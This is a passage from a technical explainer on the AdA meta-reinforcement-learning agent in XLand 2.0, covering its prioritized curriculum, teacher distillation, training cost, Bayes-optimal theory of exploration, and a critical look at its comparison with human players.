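$$f_t=\big|\,r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_0^{\,t+1}-\hat v_0^{\,t}\,\big|.$$

At step $t$, AdA predicts a value of $\hat v_0^t$. One step later, it has received the reward $r_t$ and made a new prediction, $\hat v_0^{t+1}$. The error is the difference between the first prediction and $r_t + \gamma \hat v_0^{t+1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ slightly reduces the new prediction. On a task that AdA has mastered, the error is small because rewards arrive when predicted. The error is largest on tasks where AdA sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because its prediction changes when the outcome becomes clear during the trial.

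This error can be small even when regret is large. On a solvable task where AdA never earns any reward, regret is as large as it can be, but AdA learns to expect no reward, so the prediction error is close to zero and PLR skips the task. This may help in practice, since AdA couldn't learn much from such a task yet. But it means PLR selects tasks at the edge of AdA's ability rather than those where AdA is furthest from the best possible score.

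The original form of PLR also trained on newly drawn tasks. Jiang and colleagues changed it to train only on tasks from an archive, so that it offers a robustness guarantee. If a task selector always picks the tasks with the most regret, the agent tries to reduce that regret, and the two reach an equilibrium where neither can gain by changing alone, then the agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this method as the same two steps that AdA uses, estimating regret on new tasks and training only on tasks from the archive. But AdA replaces regret with a prediction error, and there is no reason to expect its training to be near an equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

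Bauer and colleagues changed PLR in three ways to fit tasks with several trials:

- **They score only the last trial.** In the early trials, AdA is experimenting and can't know what will happen, so large errors are a normal part of learning the task. A large error in the last trial suggests that AdA still hasn't worked the task out.
- **They average the error over the steps of the trial.** A sum would favour long trials, since a 40-second trial has four times as many steps as a 10-second one.
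- **They compare each error with what is typical for that trial number.** When an episode has only one or two trials, AdA has had little time to learn, so the last-trial error is usually higher. Without a correction, the archive would fill with short episodes.

For the last correction, PLR keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ of the errors for each trial number $k$, and calculates

$$f_k=\frac{\tilde f_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

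where $\tilde f_k$ is the average error in trial $k$. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that task A ends after five trials with an error of 0.20, and that fifth-trial errors have a mean of 0.12 and a spread of 0.04. Its score is $(0.20-0.12)/0.04=2$. Task B ends after one trial with an error of 0.30, where the mean is 0.25 and the spread 0.05, so its score is 1. Task A ranks higher even though its error is smaller, because an error of 0.20 is unusual after five trials. By contrast, an error of 0.30 is close to normal on a first attempt.

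Prediction errors also tend to grow as AdA earns more reward, because there is more to predict. Bauer and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives based on the learned model. One compares the value the model predicted for the next step with the value AdA assigned on reaching it. The other makes the same comparison for the action probabilities. The team kept the simple prediction error because it gave the best final performance.

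Multi-agent AdA also needs partners. Bauer and colleagues started with a single partner that acts at random. Every 500 million steps, they added a frozen copy of AdA to the group, which would make about 140 copies over the training run. The training procedure draws a partner from this group at random, then uses PLR to decide whether to keep the combination of world, game and partner. AdA therefore practises with partners of very different ability and can't rely on its partner behaving exactly as it does.

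### Starting from a smaller teacher

Large versions of AdA learn badly from scratch, so Bauer and colleagues first trained a smaller agent in the same way and used it as a teacher. The smaller agent has 76 million parameters, 23 million of them in its Transformer. The teacher for single-agent AdA trained for 25 billion steps, and the one for multi-agent AdA for 22 billion.

For the first 4 billion steps of AdA's own training, the learner adds a distillation loss to the Muesli losses:

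$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dist}}^t=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi_0^{t+i}\,\big\|\,\hat\pi_i^t\big).$$

The loss has the same form as Muesli's policy loss, but its target is now $\tilde\pi_0^{t+i}$, the teacher's action probabilities at step $t+i$. The learner gives this loss a weight of 4.0. It also adds a small penalty on large network weights, which Bauer and colleagues found useful during this phase.

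AdA chooses all the actions during distillation. The teacher receives the same history of observations, actions and rewards, and the probabilities it gives to each possible action are AdA's training target. AdA therefore gets targets for the situations it reaches, including those caused by its own mistakes. A student that only watched the teacher play would get no guidance in situations the teacher never gets into, such as having just dropped an object off a ledge.

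Distillation also transfers the teacher's inner loop, its way of adapting within an episode. The teacher's action probabilities depend on everything that has happened in the episode, so after a failed experiment they shift towards trying something else. To match them, AdA has to respond to the history in the same way. The other losses still depend on reward throughout this phase. After 4 billion steps the distillation loss is removed, so AdA can move away from the teacher's behaviour. For single-agent AdA, distillation covers only 4% of the training steps.

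Researchers call this use of a teacher kickstarting. The student here is much larger than the teacher, whereas distillation more often compresses a large network into a small one. Earlier projects that trained agents in successive generations, including Stooke and colleagues' work on the first XLand, gave the early generations extra rewards for partial progress or trained many agents with different settings and kept the best, but Bauer and colleagues used neither method.

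### The two final agents and what they cost

| | Single-agent AdA | Multi-agent AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 169 million | 265 million |
| Parameters in total | 353 million | 533 million |
| Size of the vector for each step | 1,536 | 1,920 |
| Transformer layers | 6 | 6 |
| Effective memory length | 1,800 steps | 1,800 steps |
| Training tasks | pool of 25 billion | half one-player, half two-player |
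| Curriculum | PLR | PLR |
| Teacher's training | 25 billion steps | 22 billion steps |
| AdA's training | 100 billion steps | 70 billion steps |

Bauer and colleagues trained single-agent AdA on 64 TPUv3 devices, Google's chips for machine learning. Training took about five weeks, one for the teacher and four for AdA. AdA was still improving when training ended.

The outer loop needed 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 0.13 seconds per step, to produce an agent that adapts to a new task in minutes. If each batch of 144 recordings leads to one weight update, the learner updated the weights about 8.7 million times.

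For a network the size of single-agent AdA, Bauer and colleagues estimate that an actor used about 17.6 billion arithmetic operations per step to play, and the learner about 3.2 billion per step to train. An actor has to run the Transformer on one step at a time, since the next image depends on the action it takes, while the learner can process 80 steps together. Bauer and colleagues suspect that their chips handled the single steps inefficiently. These estimates add up to about $2\times10^{21}$ operations over the whole run, not counting the play that PLR used to evaluate tasks. The estimated total for multi-agent AdA is almost the same, because its network is larger but it trained for fewer steps.

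### A different account of AdA's design

Hoppmann and Scholz, in their 2026 survey, instead present AdA as a Transformer-based version of VariBAD, a meta-RL method from 2019. VariBAD trains a recurrent network to turn the history of play into a probability distribution over a hidden code that represents the current task. This distribution is an explicit belief about the task, which is broad when the agent knows little and narrows as evidence comes in. The policy receives the belief as an input, so the agent can act differently when it is unsure.

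VariBAD also trains the belief with a separate loss. A second network, the decoder, uses the code to predict what the environment will do and what reward it will give, and the loss measures the error in these predictions. Another part of the loss keeps each new belief close to the previous one. Hoppmann and Scholz say that AdA has the same three parts: a policy, a decoder, and an encoder that outputs a distribution over tasks.

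In their own paper, Bauer and colleagues call the method "model-based RL²", after the memory-based approach of Duan and colleagues. They cite VariBAD only in their review of related work, as one of several approaches that use hidden task codes, and they contrast these with their own. Their Transformer outputs an ordinary vector, and the paper's equations and list of settings include no loss that trains it to represent a distribution over tasks, as VariBAD's extra loss does.

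The confusion may come from Muesli's learned model, which predicts future rewards from the history of play, as VariBAD's decoder does. But AdA's model doesn't predict what the agent will see, and it starts from a single vector instead of a distribution over tasks. The survey also says the model is for planning, although Muesli was designed to work without deep search. The survey's figure for the length of distillation is four billion weight updates, but Bauer and colleagues count four billion steps of experience, or roughly 350,000 updates if each batch produces one.

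In a VariBAD agent, researchers could inspect the belief directly and watch it narrow after each experiment, because the designers built a component to represent it. AdA's designers didn't build one. If AdA keeps track of which rules are still possible, it learned to do so through reward and distillation, and researchers would have to search for that information in the Transformer's activations.

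## What theory predicts, and one test of it

An agent that optimised the meta-RL objective perfectly would keep track of which tasks are still possible, and would give up reward for information only if it could use the information later. Researchers have checked this on small problems where they can calculate the ideal behaviour. AdA's tasks are too complicated for that calculation, but one experiment tests whether AdA explores more when it has more trials left.

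### Why the best policy tracks the possible tasks

Let $P(m)$ be the probability that training draws task $m$, and let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, meaning everything the agent has observed, done and received in the episode so far. The objective from the first section gives a policy $\pi$ the value

$$J(\pi)=\sum_m P(m)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{kT-1}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;m,\pi\Big].$$

The policy depends on $h_t$ but never on $m$, which the agent can't see. If two tasks have produced the same history, the agent must treat them alike, so the best it can do is weigh each task by its probability given that history. This probability is the posterior, and Bayes' rule updates it at every step:

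$$P(m\mid h_{t+1})\;\propto\;P(m\mid h_t)\;P(x_{t+1},r_t\mid m,h_t,a_t).$$

A task becomes more probable if it made the latest observation and reward likely. In "3 spheres jumbled", the posterior starts at 1/3 for each sphere. If the left sphere does nothing, its probability falls to zero and the other two rise to 1/2 each.

The value of a history under the best possible play is then

$$V(h_t)=\max_a\sum_m P(m\mid h_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})\;\big|\;m,h_t,a\,\big].$$

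The objective has no exploration bonus, so exploring helps only by raising $V(h_{t+1})$. A discovery raises this term only if it could change what the agent does later. Information therefore has no value at the last step of an episode and more value when many trials remain.

Nobody can solve this equation for XLand, but *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why ordinary training can approximate the solution. Suppose that during training an agent plays 900 episodes of "3 spheres jumbled" and always tries the left sphere first. It fails in about 600 of them, and the correct sphere is the middle one in about 300 of those and the right-hand one in the other 300. When the outer loop improves the agent's behaviour after such a failure, it averages over these 600 episodes, in which the tasks already occur in the posterior's proportions. The network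 therefore only has to fit the reward, and nobody has to compute a posterior.

The memory doesn't need to hold the whole history either. To predict the next toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, an agent needs only the number of heads and tails so far, $n_H$ and $n_T$. The probability of heads is $(n_H+1)/(n_H+n_T+2)$, whatever the order of the earlier tosses. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the one the counts would produce.

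The argument assumes that training finds the best solution, which they call "a very strong assumption". The network also has to be able to represent that solution, and the number of different histories it must handle can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Even if the network can represent the best solution, training may not find it, as happened when Duan and colleagues trained a network on the problem with 50 levers.

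Ortega and colleagues also argue that this kind of learning can arise without anyone setting up a family of tasks. If a network with finitely many memory states learns from one endless stream of data, at least one of those states must recur infinitely often. Each time it recurs, the network starts a new stretch of data from the same memory, while the process that generates the data may be in a different state. This has the same structure as clearing an agent's memory and drawing a new task, so updating the weights on a long enough window amounts to meta-learning. They add that designers can't easily control what such a network learns to learn, and call the possible side effects an open problem in AI safety.

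### Fourteen problems with known answers

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 small problems whose best solutions they could calculate. In ten of them, a network predicted the next draw from a random source with unknown settings, such as a biased coin. In the other four, it chose between two levers with unknown payouts. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the team trained ten recurrent networks on each problem.

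For the prediction problems, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the ideal ones. For the lever problems, they compared the reward earned, because several strategies can be equally good. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training, but by the end they behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents.

Matching behaviour doesn't show that the two agents do the same thing internally. Mikulik and colleagues therefore used the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that, given the same inputs, both move to matching states and give the same outputs. They fed a trained network and an ideal agent the same inputs, trained a small network to translate between their memory states, and measured the errors.

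Translating the trained network's states into the ideal agent's states worked very well, but the reverse translation often gave the wrong outputs, probably because the networks store more information than they need. The ideal agent reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The trained network may store these as two different states, and no translation can turn one state into two.

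In a control, untrained networks often matched the ideal agent's states about as well as trained ones did, since a large random recurrent network keeps a distinct trace of almost any input. Matching states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

Mikulik and colleagues say their result applies when the network can represent the best policy and training converges to it. Bauer and colleagues cite this work and that of Ortega and colleagues when they say an agent like AdA can converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour. But AdA was still improving when its training stopped. The theory also assumes a fixed $P(m)$, whereas AdA's curriculum keeps changing which tasks it trains on. Even if AdA were fully trained, it would be Bayes-optimal for the curriculum's mixture of tasks, not the test set's.

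### A safe option and an unknown one

A small example shows what the theory predicts about the number of trials. In each trial, an agent chooses between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 1, and an unknown option. The unknown option's reward is fixed for the whole episode, at 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise at 0.

With one trial, the safe option wins, because the unknown one pays only 0.75 on average. With two trials, the agent can try the unknown option first, keep it if it pays 3, and switch to the safe one if it pays nothing:

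$$\underbrace{0.75}_{\text{trial 1}}+\underbrace{\tfrac14\cdot 3+\tfrac34\cdot 1}_{\text{trial 2}}=2.25.$$

Playing safe twice pays 2, so the experiment is worth it, although the agent gives up 0.25 in the first trial.

Discounting can make playing safe the better choice. If a reward one trial later counts for a fraction $\delta$ of an immediate one, experimenting is worth $0.75+1.5\delta$ and playing safe is worth $1+\delta$, so experimenting is better only if $\delta$ is above 0.5. With $k$ trials, the condition becomes $\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^{k-1}>0.5$. AdA's discount applies at every step, so $\delta$ depends on the length of the trials.

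| Discount per step | Trial length | $\delta$ | Experimenting pays with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 40 seconds (300 steps) | 0.74 | 2 or more trials |
| 0.997 | 40 seconds | 0.41 | 3 or more trials |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds (75 steps) | 0.47 | 3 or more trials |
| 0.99 | 40 seconds | 0.05 | no number of trials |

At AdA's discount of 0.99, the experiment is never worth running if trials last longer than about 15 seconds. A bigger prize would change these figures, but a Bayes-optimal agent with AdA's discount would still skip many experiments that look sensible to a person.

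The ideal agent is also indifferent to risk. With two undiscounted trials, experimenting yields 6 in a quarter of episodes and 1 in the rest. The agent experiments because the average of 2.25 is higher than the safe total of 2, even though it ends up with less than 2 in three episodes out of four. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a limitation of meta-training, because people are often averse to risk and to unknown odds. It proposes changes to training that make agents sensitive to both.

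### AdA with one trial and with eight

In an appendix to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer and colleagues checked whether AdA uses the number of trials remaining. They ran AdA on the 1,000 held-out test tasks in episodes of one trial and in episodes of eight, and compared its first-trial scores. If AdA gave up early reward for information, those scores should be lower when seven more trials follow. The two sets of scores were almost identical across the whole range of tasks.

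They offer two explanations for why AdA ignores the number of trials. Doing so may be the best policy for XLand 2.0 tasks. Or it may be a limitation of the training, which counts reward from every trial but discounts later reward, and so may make AdA short-sighted.

Both explanations are plausible, and they overlap. Many XLand tasks offer no early reward to give up, so the best first move may be the same whether one trial remains or eight. When a task does offer an early reward, the table suggests that the discount would often make giving it up a bad choice. AdA could therefore produce this result even if its policy is close to the best one for its objective.

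The design of the test leaves another possibility. AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials, and its input counts the remaining trials only up to five, then uses a separate signal for more than five. AdA may never have received that signal in training, so it may not have learned what it means. Comparing one trial with six would avoid this problem.

Identical scores could also come from an agent that explores by a simpler rule. Thompson sampling draws one possible task from the posterior and does whatever would be best for that task. In the example above, it would try the unknown option a quarter of the time, however many trials remained. Ortega and colleagues show how to train such an agent by having it imitate experts who know which task they are in. AdA's teacher doesn't know the task, so distillation gives no particular reason to expect AdA to use Thompson sampling.

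A better test would use tasks with a safe option. One of the probe tasks, "Crafting tree, hidden shortcut", comes close. The player can read a set of rules that lead to the goal object, but a hidden rule offers a faster way. A player with a single trial should probably follow the visible rules, while one with several short trials could use part of the first to look for the shortcut.

### Why training can get stuck on the safe option

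Even if the discount is high enough for experimenting to increase total reward, training might not produce an agent that experiments, as *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) showed. Experimenting helps only if the agent then acts on the result, which a network can't do reliably early in training. In the two-trial example, suppose the agent tries the unknown option and then makes the right second choice with probability $q$. Its average total is $1+1.25q$, which beats the safe total of 2 only if $q$ is above 0.8. Until $q$ passes 0.8, the outer loop makes experimenting less likely, and an agent that never experiments gets no practice at using the results.

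Norman and Clune built test problems with this structure. In one, the first lever always gave more reward than the average lever but less than the best one. RL² collected 56.1 units of reward, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In two other problems, Dark Treasure Rooms and Ray Maze, RL² and two later meta-RL methods scored close to zero. The meta-RL methods did much better on versions of two of the problems that didn't require giving up reward, which suggests that having to give up reward caused the failure.

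The paper's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies that share most of their weights. The exploit policy learns to score as highly as it can in a single trial. The explore policy is rewarded when the exploit policy scores better after seeing what it found, so its low scores aren't penalized. After training, the method tries different numbers of exploring trials and keeps the one that gives the highest total reward. First-Explore scored 127.7 on the lever problem, and 2.0 and 0.47 on the other two, where the best competing method scored 0.2 and 0.07. One drawback is that the number of exploring trials is the same for every task, so the agent keeps exploring even if it finds the answer at once.

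Norman and Clune cite AdA's trial-count test as evidence that AdA always maximised its reward in the current trial, and suggest that it might struggle on tasks that require sacrificing some of that reward. This goes further than Bauer and colleagues' result, which shows only that the number of trials had no visible effect on scores. Norman and Clune didn't run AdA, so nobody has shown that its training got stuck maximising reward in the current trial.

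Later work suggests that training on reward alone can produce exploration under some conditions. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a Transformer trained only to collect reward beat Thompson sampling on a problem with three levers. Each problem recurred for 30 episodes on average, and the discount between episodes was 0.9. Exploration disappeared when problems recurred less often or the network's memory was too short.

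Other researchers change how training counts reward. *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents over several attempts, uses one discount within an attempt and another between attempts. This prevents the problem in the last row of the table, where long attempts make later ones worthless. The method also rewards each attempt for its improvement on the previous one. With two attempts and no discounting, these rewards add up to the second attempt's score, so a poor first attempt does not lower the total. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an optional setting that gives chosen exploration attempts zero reward during training, though the agent can still use what it saw in them.

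These changes matter for AdA because it is trained and tested on different measures of reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes scoring an agent on its total reward over all attempts from scoring it only after some free attempts to explore. AdA trains on the total, but Bauer and colleagues report the score of the last trial, which makes all earlier trials free. In the two-trial example, an agent scored on the last trial alone should always try the unknown option first, because this raises its expected score from 1 to 1.5. An agent trained on the discounted total might not try that option first.

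### Learning a task or recognising it

If the theory describes AdA correctly, it also raises the question of whether AdA learns at all during an episode. Under Bayes' rule, a task that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that the possible tasks are those that training can draw, and that the real one is among them. A sceptic could conclude that all the learning happened in the outer loop, and that AdA's trials only identify which familiar task it faces.

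The reply is that this description also fits much of what people call learning. In one of Ortega and colleagues' examples, the possible explanations for a sequence include every computer program, with shorter programs more probable. An agent that started from this set could come to predict any pattern that a program can generate, so calling it mere recognition would say little. AdA also can't store a list of $10^{40}$ tasks. If it represents rules as combinations of objects and predicates, it can give some probability to a combination that never occurred in training. The disagreement is then about how wide AdA's set of possibilities is. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to say how far the abilities of large agents amount to genuine meta-learning. (The same question comes up for language models, whose in-context learning some researchers also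 describe as Bayesian inference.)

Some evidence rules out the simplest kinds of recognition. AdA can't tell the look-alike probe tasks apart by their appearance, and it can't recall a stored solution to a held-out game. But an agent that recognises familiar kinds of rules could pass both tests.

To separate the two views, researchers would need a task that lies outside the training family but that an agent could still solve from feedback. A rule with several conditions would work, because AdA never met one. For example, a small world could have a few objects and one hidden rule, which creates the goal object only when a purple sphere and a black pyramid are both near a yellow cube. An agent that considers only single-condition rules would try each pair of objects, see nothing happen, and rule out every pair. It would then have no good explanation left, and more trials wouldn't help it much.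 An agent that can learn beyond its training family would start trying three objects together, and its score would rise over the following trials.

Researchers would need to hide the rule completely, because a visible second condition would fill parts of the input that were always empty in training, and AdA might fail for that reason alone. They would also need to test AdA in the same world with a single-condition rule, to check that it can handle the objects. One success could be an accident, so they should check whether AdA repeats it, even after they move the objects so that retracing the same route no longer works. Bauer and colleagues didn't run a test like this. AdA's failures on a few unusual probe tasks fit the recognition view, but some of those tasks are also hard to control.

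## Tests on unseen tasks and against human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator and on the 58 probe tasks. They also had 100 people play the 30 single-player probe tasks, and they claim from this comparison that AdA adapts as quickly as humans.

### Scoring the last trial

The team ran AdA in episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials. AdA had trained on episodes of one to six trials, so the two longest lengths were new to it. They counted only the reward from the final trial of each episode. The results for five and eight trials therefore come from separate episodes, and AdA started each one with an empty memory.

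Raw rewards mean little across tasks, because a long trial with an easy goal offers far more reward than a short trial with a hard one. The team therefore divided AdA's reward by what a reference agent earned on the same task:

$$S_m(k)=\frac{R_m(k)}{\max_{j\le 13} R^{\mathrm{ref}}_m(j)}.$$

Here $R_m(k)$ is AdA's reward in the last of $k$ trials on task $m$. The denominator is the reference agent's best last-trial reward at any episode length up to 13.

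To make the reference agent, Bauer and colleagues took a copy of AdA from 40 billion steps into its training and trained it on the test tasks until it stopped improving, which took less than half a billion further steps. They did the same for the probe tasks. The reference agent's weights have therefore adapted to tasks that AdA sees for the first time. A score of 1 means that AdA, after a few trials, does as well as the reference agent. Scores can go above 1 because of noise or because AdA is better at that task.

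The reference agent isn't a perfect player. If the best possible trial on a task earns a reward of 200, but the reference agent learned only a slow solution that earns 50, then AdA can earn 40 and score 40/50, or 0.8, which looks close to mastery. The problem is worse on tasks that the reference agent fails, because more training doesn't help an agent that never finds any reward to learn from. The team's fine-tuned agent failed "Spacer tool" and "Transform to transport", two probe tasks that forbid the player to touch the objects it has to move. On tasks like these, a high score could mean only that AdA fails about as badly as the reference agent. If the reference agent earns nothing, the score is undefined.

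For the 30 single-player probe tasks, Bauer and colleagues also plot the raw rewards, so readers can see where this happens. They report only relative scores for the generated tasks.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* summarises AdA's scores across many tasks with the median and the 20th percentile, because a few outlying tasks can dominate an average. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means that AdA scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks.

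The scores are noisy because AdA samples its actions from a probability distribution and the avatar faces a random direction at the start of each trial. On the probe tasks, the standard deviation of a single run was as high as 0.43. The team averaged 50 runs for every task and episode length, which reduced the maximum standard deviation of the averaged score to 0.06.

### A thousand generated tasks

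Bauer and colleagues report these results for single-agent AdA on the generated tasks:

| | 1 trial | 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

Scores rose with more trials on more than 80% of the tasks, and the biggest gain came from the second trial. The gains continued at 8 and 13 trials, beyond the range used in training.

Because the weights are fixed, these gains must come from the agent's memory. Chance could explain an improvement in a single run, but not in the average over 50 runs and hundreds of tasks.

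AdA did well on many of these tasks at the first attempt and earned some reward on 88% of them, perhaps helped by the rules it could read. A few more trials can't add much to a first score of 0.9, so the gains matter most on the hard tasks and are clearest at the 20th percentile. With one trial, AdA got almost no reward on the hardest fifth of the tasks. With 13 trials, it still scored below 0.8 on 28% of the tasks, and it isn't clear from these percentages whether it failed to find the solution there or found it and carried it out slowly.

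AdA learned to adapt over long episodes without becoming worse at first attempts. The team trained a second agent in the same way, except that every training episode had only one trial, and AdA's first-trial scores matched this agent's. This result agrees with the trial-count test described earlier, in which AdA didn't give up early reward for information.

### From dead end to refinement

"Wrong pair disappears", where one hidden rule creates the black cube and the other destroys its ingredients, shows what happens between a low score and a high one. Bauer and colleagues show an example episode with trials of 20 seconds:

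1. In the first trial, AdA brings together a pair of objects that triggers the destructive rule. The trial is lost, and AdA scores 0.
2. In the second trial, after 20 seconds of experience, it finds the pair that creates the black cube. It picks up the cube and scores 13.
3. In the third trial, it goes for the right objects by a better route and scores 16.

These are raw rewards, not relative scores. The team calls the three stages exploration, success and refinement, and reports the same pattern on many of the probe tasks. Averaged over many episodes, AdA's reward on this task increases with the number of trials and comes close to the reference agent's with eight trials.

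AdA gains by finding the right pair in a larger share of episodes and by getting the cube sooner once it knows the pair, so it holds the cube for longer.

Bauer and colleagues describe the early trials as "hypothesis-driven exploration". The recordings fit this description, since AdA tries different combinations and moves on after a dead end. But an agent that tried combinations at random would also hit the dead end in some episodes and find the right combination in others. Unlike a random agent, one that was testing hypotheses wouldn't repeat a combination it had already ruled out. The team could have compared how often AdA and a random player repeat failed combinations, but they report no such count. Their website describes the recordings as "common behavioural patterns", so they don't represent AdA's behaviour in every episode.

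The refinement stage is better evidence that AdA uses its memory, because AdA has to remember the solution in order to repeat it faster. But it could do this without knowing the rule. The objects return to the same places in each trial, so AdA would only need to remember where to go and what to pick up there.

### One hundred human players

For the human comparison, Bauer and colleagues recruited and paid 100 people from an internal crowdsourcing pool. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty, which taught them the mouse and keyboard controls and how production rules work. Then they played the 30 single-player probe tasks.

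The researchers could clear AdA's memory and run the same task again, but they couldn't do this with people, so each player attempted each task only once. An episode lasted one, two, three, five or eight trials, and its length could change from task to task for the same player. Each player had a different order of tasks, so that anything people learned from earlier tasks would average out, and the team kept similar tasks apart in each order. Of the 3,000 planned episodes, 3.4% failed for technical reasons such as dropped connections. That left an average of 19.3 players, and at least 17, for each combination of task and episode length.

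The median scores of AdA and the human players over the 30 tasks both rose with more trials. The team's plots of raw rewards for each task show that both improved on most tasks, and that AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few trials. The team concludes that AdA adapts on a human timescale.

About 19 players per point is a small sample. If people's scores on a task vary as much as AdA's most variable scores (standard deviation 0.43), the average of 19 scores has a standard error of about 0.10. The points on the human curve also come from different people, because nobody played the same task at two episode lengths. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), which compares people with language-model agents, reports that human learning curves can vary substantially even when the interface and instructions stay fixed. Taking the median over 30 tasks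 reduces some of this variation, so the upward trend is more reliable than any small difference between the two curves.

### What the comparison measures

The people and AdA didn't play under the same conditions, and the differences favour different sides.

- **Lag.** The players controlled the game over a network, and some of them reported occasional delays. Lag makes precise movement harder and probably lowered their scores.
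- **Image.** People saw the world at 800 by 600 pixels and AdA at 96 by 72, so people had about 70 times as many pixels. This makes it easier to recognise a distant object.
- **Reading time.** Before each trial, people had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules. They could also use the pause to think about what had gone wrong in the previous trial. For AdA, the next trial starts at the next step.

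The pauses also affect what "timescale" means. The comparison counts trials, which lasted the same number of seconds for people and AdA. If it counted the time people spent reading and thinking, AdA would look faster.

Bauer and colleagues added a second plot that rescales each group's curve to correct for systematic differences such as lag. They wrote in the first version of their paper that they divided each group's scores by its own maximum, and in the conference version that they also subtracted its minimum. AdA's curve lies above the human one on this plot, and they conclude in the conference version that AdA improves on a timescale at least as short as people's.

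An invented example shows how much this rescaling removes:

| | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | After subtracting the minimum and dividing by the new maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Player B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

Player A's rescaled curve is higher, although player B gained more in every trial and eight times as much in total. The rescaled plot therefore measures how soon each group gets close to its own best level, not how good that level is. Dividing by the maximum also corrects for lag only if lag lowers all scores by the same proportion, which seems unlikely, since a delay might add a second to a simple task and ruin one that requires careful handling. The raw rewards for each task are better evidence of AdA's speed because they don't depend on the rescaling.

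AdA had another advantage because the team chose the training settings for their best agent with a measure based on the probe tasks. For each candidate agent, they took the median score at every episode length, and they ranked one agent above another only if it was better overall without being worse at any length. The team never trained AdA's weights on the probe tasks, but they picked settings that worked well on them. The measure didn't use the generated tasks, so those are the cleaner test of AdA, but people didn't play them.

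Comparisons with human players also depend on which people are included. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each of its unfamiliar games, then compared the best one, three and five human records per game with the results of language-model agents. The best human records beat the agents overall. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with a pool of recently trained players, so their result concerns typical performance, not what a skilled person can do. *Learn2Play Bench* also counted how often a player followed a poor attempt with a new personal best, which was 33% of the time for people and 22% for agents. The same count for AdA would show how often it recovers from a dead end, which a median curve doesn't show.

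### Centuries of practice

AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of play if each step is one of its decisions. Bauer and colleagues use "steps" and "frames" for the same quantity, though, and if a step is one simulation frame, at 30 frames per second, the total is about 105 years. An eight-trial test lasts at most five minutes and 20 seconds.

The human players also had prior experience. They had handled objects all their lives, many had probably played video games, and they had 23 practice tasks to learn how XLand works. The phrase "as quickly as humans" therefore applies only to the last stage of learning, when both the agent and the players already know what kind of game they are playing and have to work out a particular task.

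Even so, ordinary reinforcement-learning agents don't have this last stage. An experiment in *PlayTrain* (2026), which presents a framework for training agents on generated browser games, gives an idea of how much practice they usually need. Twenty people played eight games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. Agents matched the average human score on six of the games, taking a million steps on one game and 81 million on another. They practised on the same games they were tested on, which the people had barely seen. AdA does its long practice on other tasks and then needs only a few trials on a new one.

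Ordinary agents can also perform much worse after small changes to a task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compared people and agents on 15 Atari games and on easier versions of the same games. People adapted easily, but the agents' scores dropped severely on most of the easier versions. Each of those agents had trained on one unchanging game, whereas AdA trained on tasks with changing rules, which rewarded it for finding out what was different. The Atari experiment didn't include AdA, and its changes went beyond what the agents had trained on, while AdA's probe tasks use familiar objects and predicates.

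### Tasks that only people or only AdA solved

People and AdA performed very differently on a few tasks, which the medians don't show. In "Spacer tool", the player has to bring two objects close together, but both disappear if the player lifts or bumps into them. People can solve this by pushing the objects with a third one, but AdA can't. Bauer and colleagues point out that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had little chance to learn it in training.

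Even if AdA worked out that it must not touch the objects, it would still need to think of using a tool and be able to push with one. The reference agent also failed, although it had trained on this very task. People have used sticks, brooms and spoons, so they can bring the idea of using a tool from outside the simulation.

"Small workstation, all rules visible" requires no discovery, because every player can read all the rules. Eight objects stand near the player on top of a tall plateau, and the player has to combine them by triggering five rules, some more than once. A careless push can knock an object off the edge. AdA solved this task and people didn't, probably because it requires such precise control. Lag and an unfamiliar mouse-and-keyboard scheme would matter more here than on almost any other task, so the result is weak evidence about how people and AdA compare as learners.

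In both cases, the score depends on how well a player finds out how the task works, plans, and carries out the plan, so a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong. Several probe tasks come in two versions, one with visible rules and one with hidden rules, and the team could compare scores on the two to separate these abilities. If a player does well when the rules are visible and badly when they are hidden, the difficulty lies in discovering the rules.

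On the project's website, the team also published recordings of additional tasks that AdA can't solve or barely improves on.

### Two players

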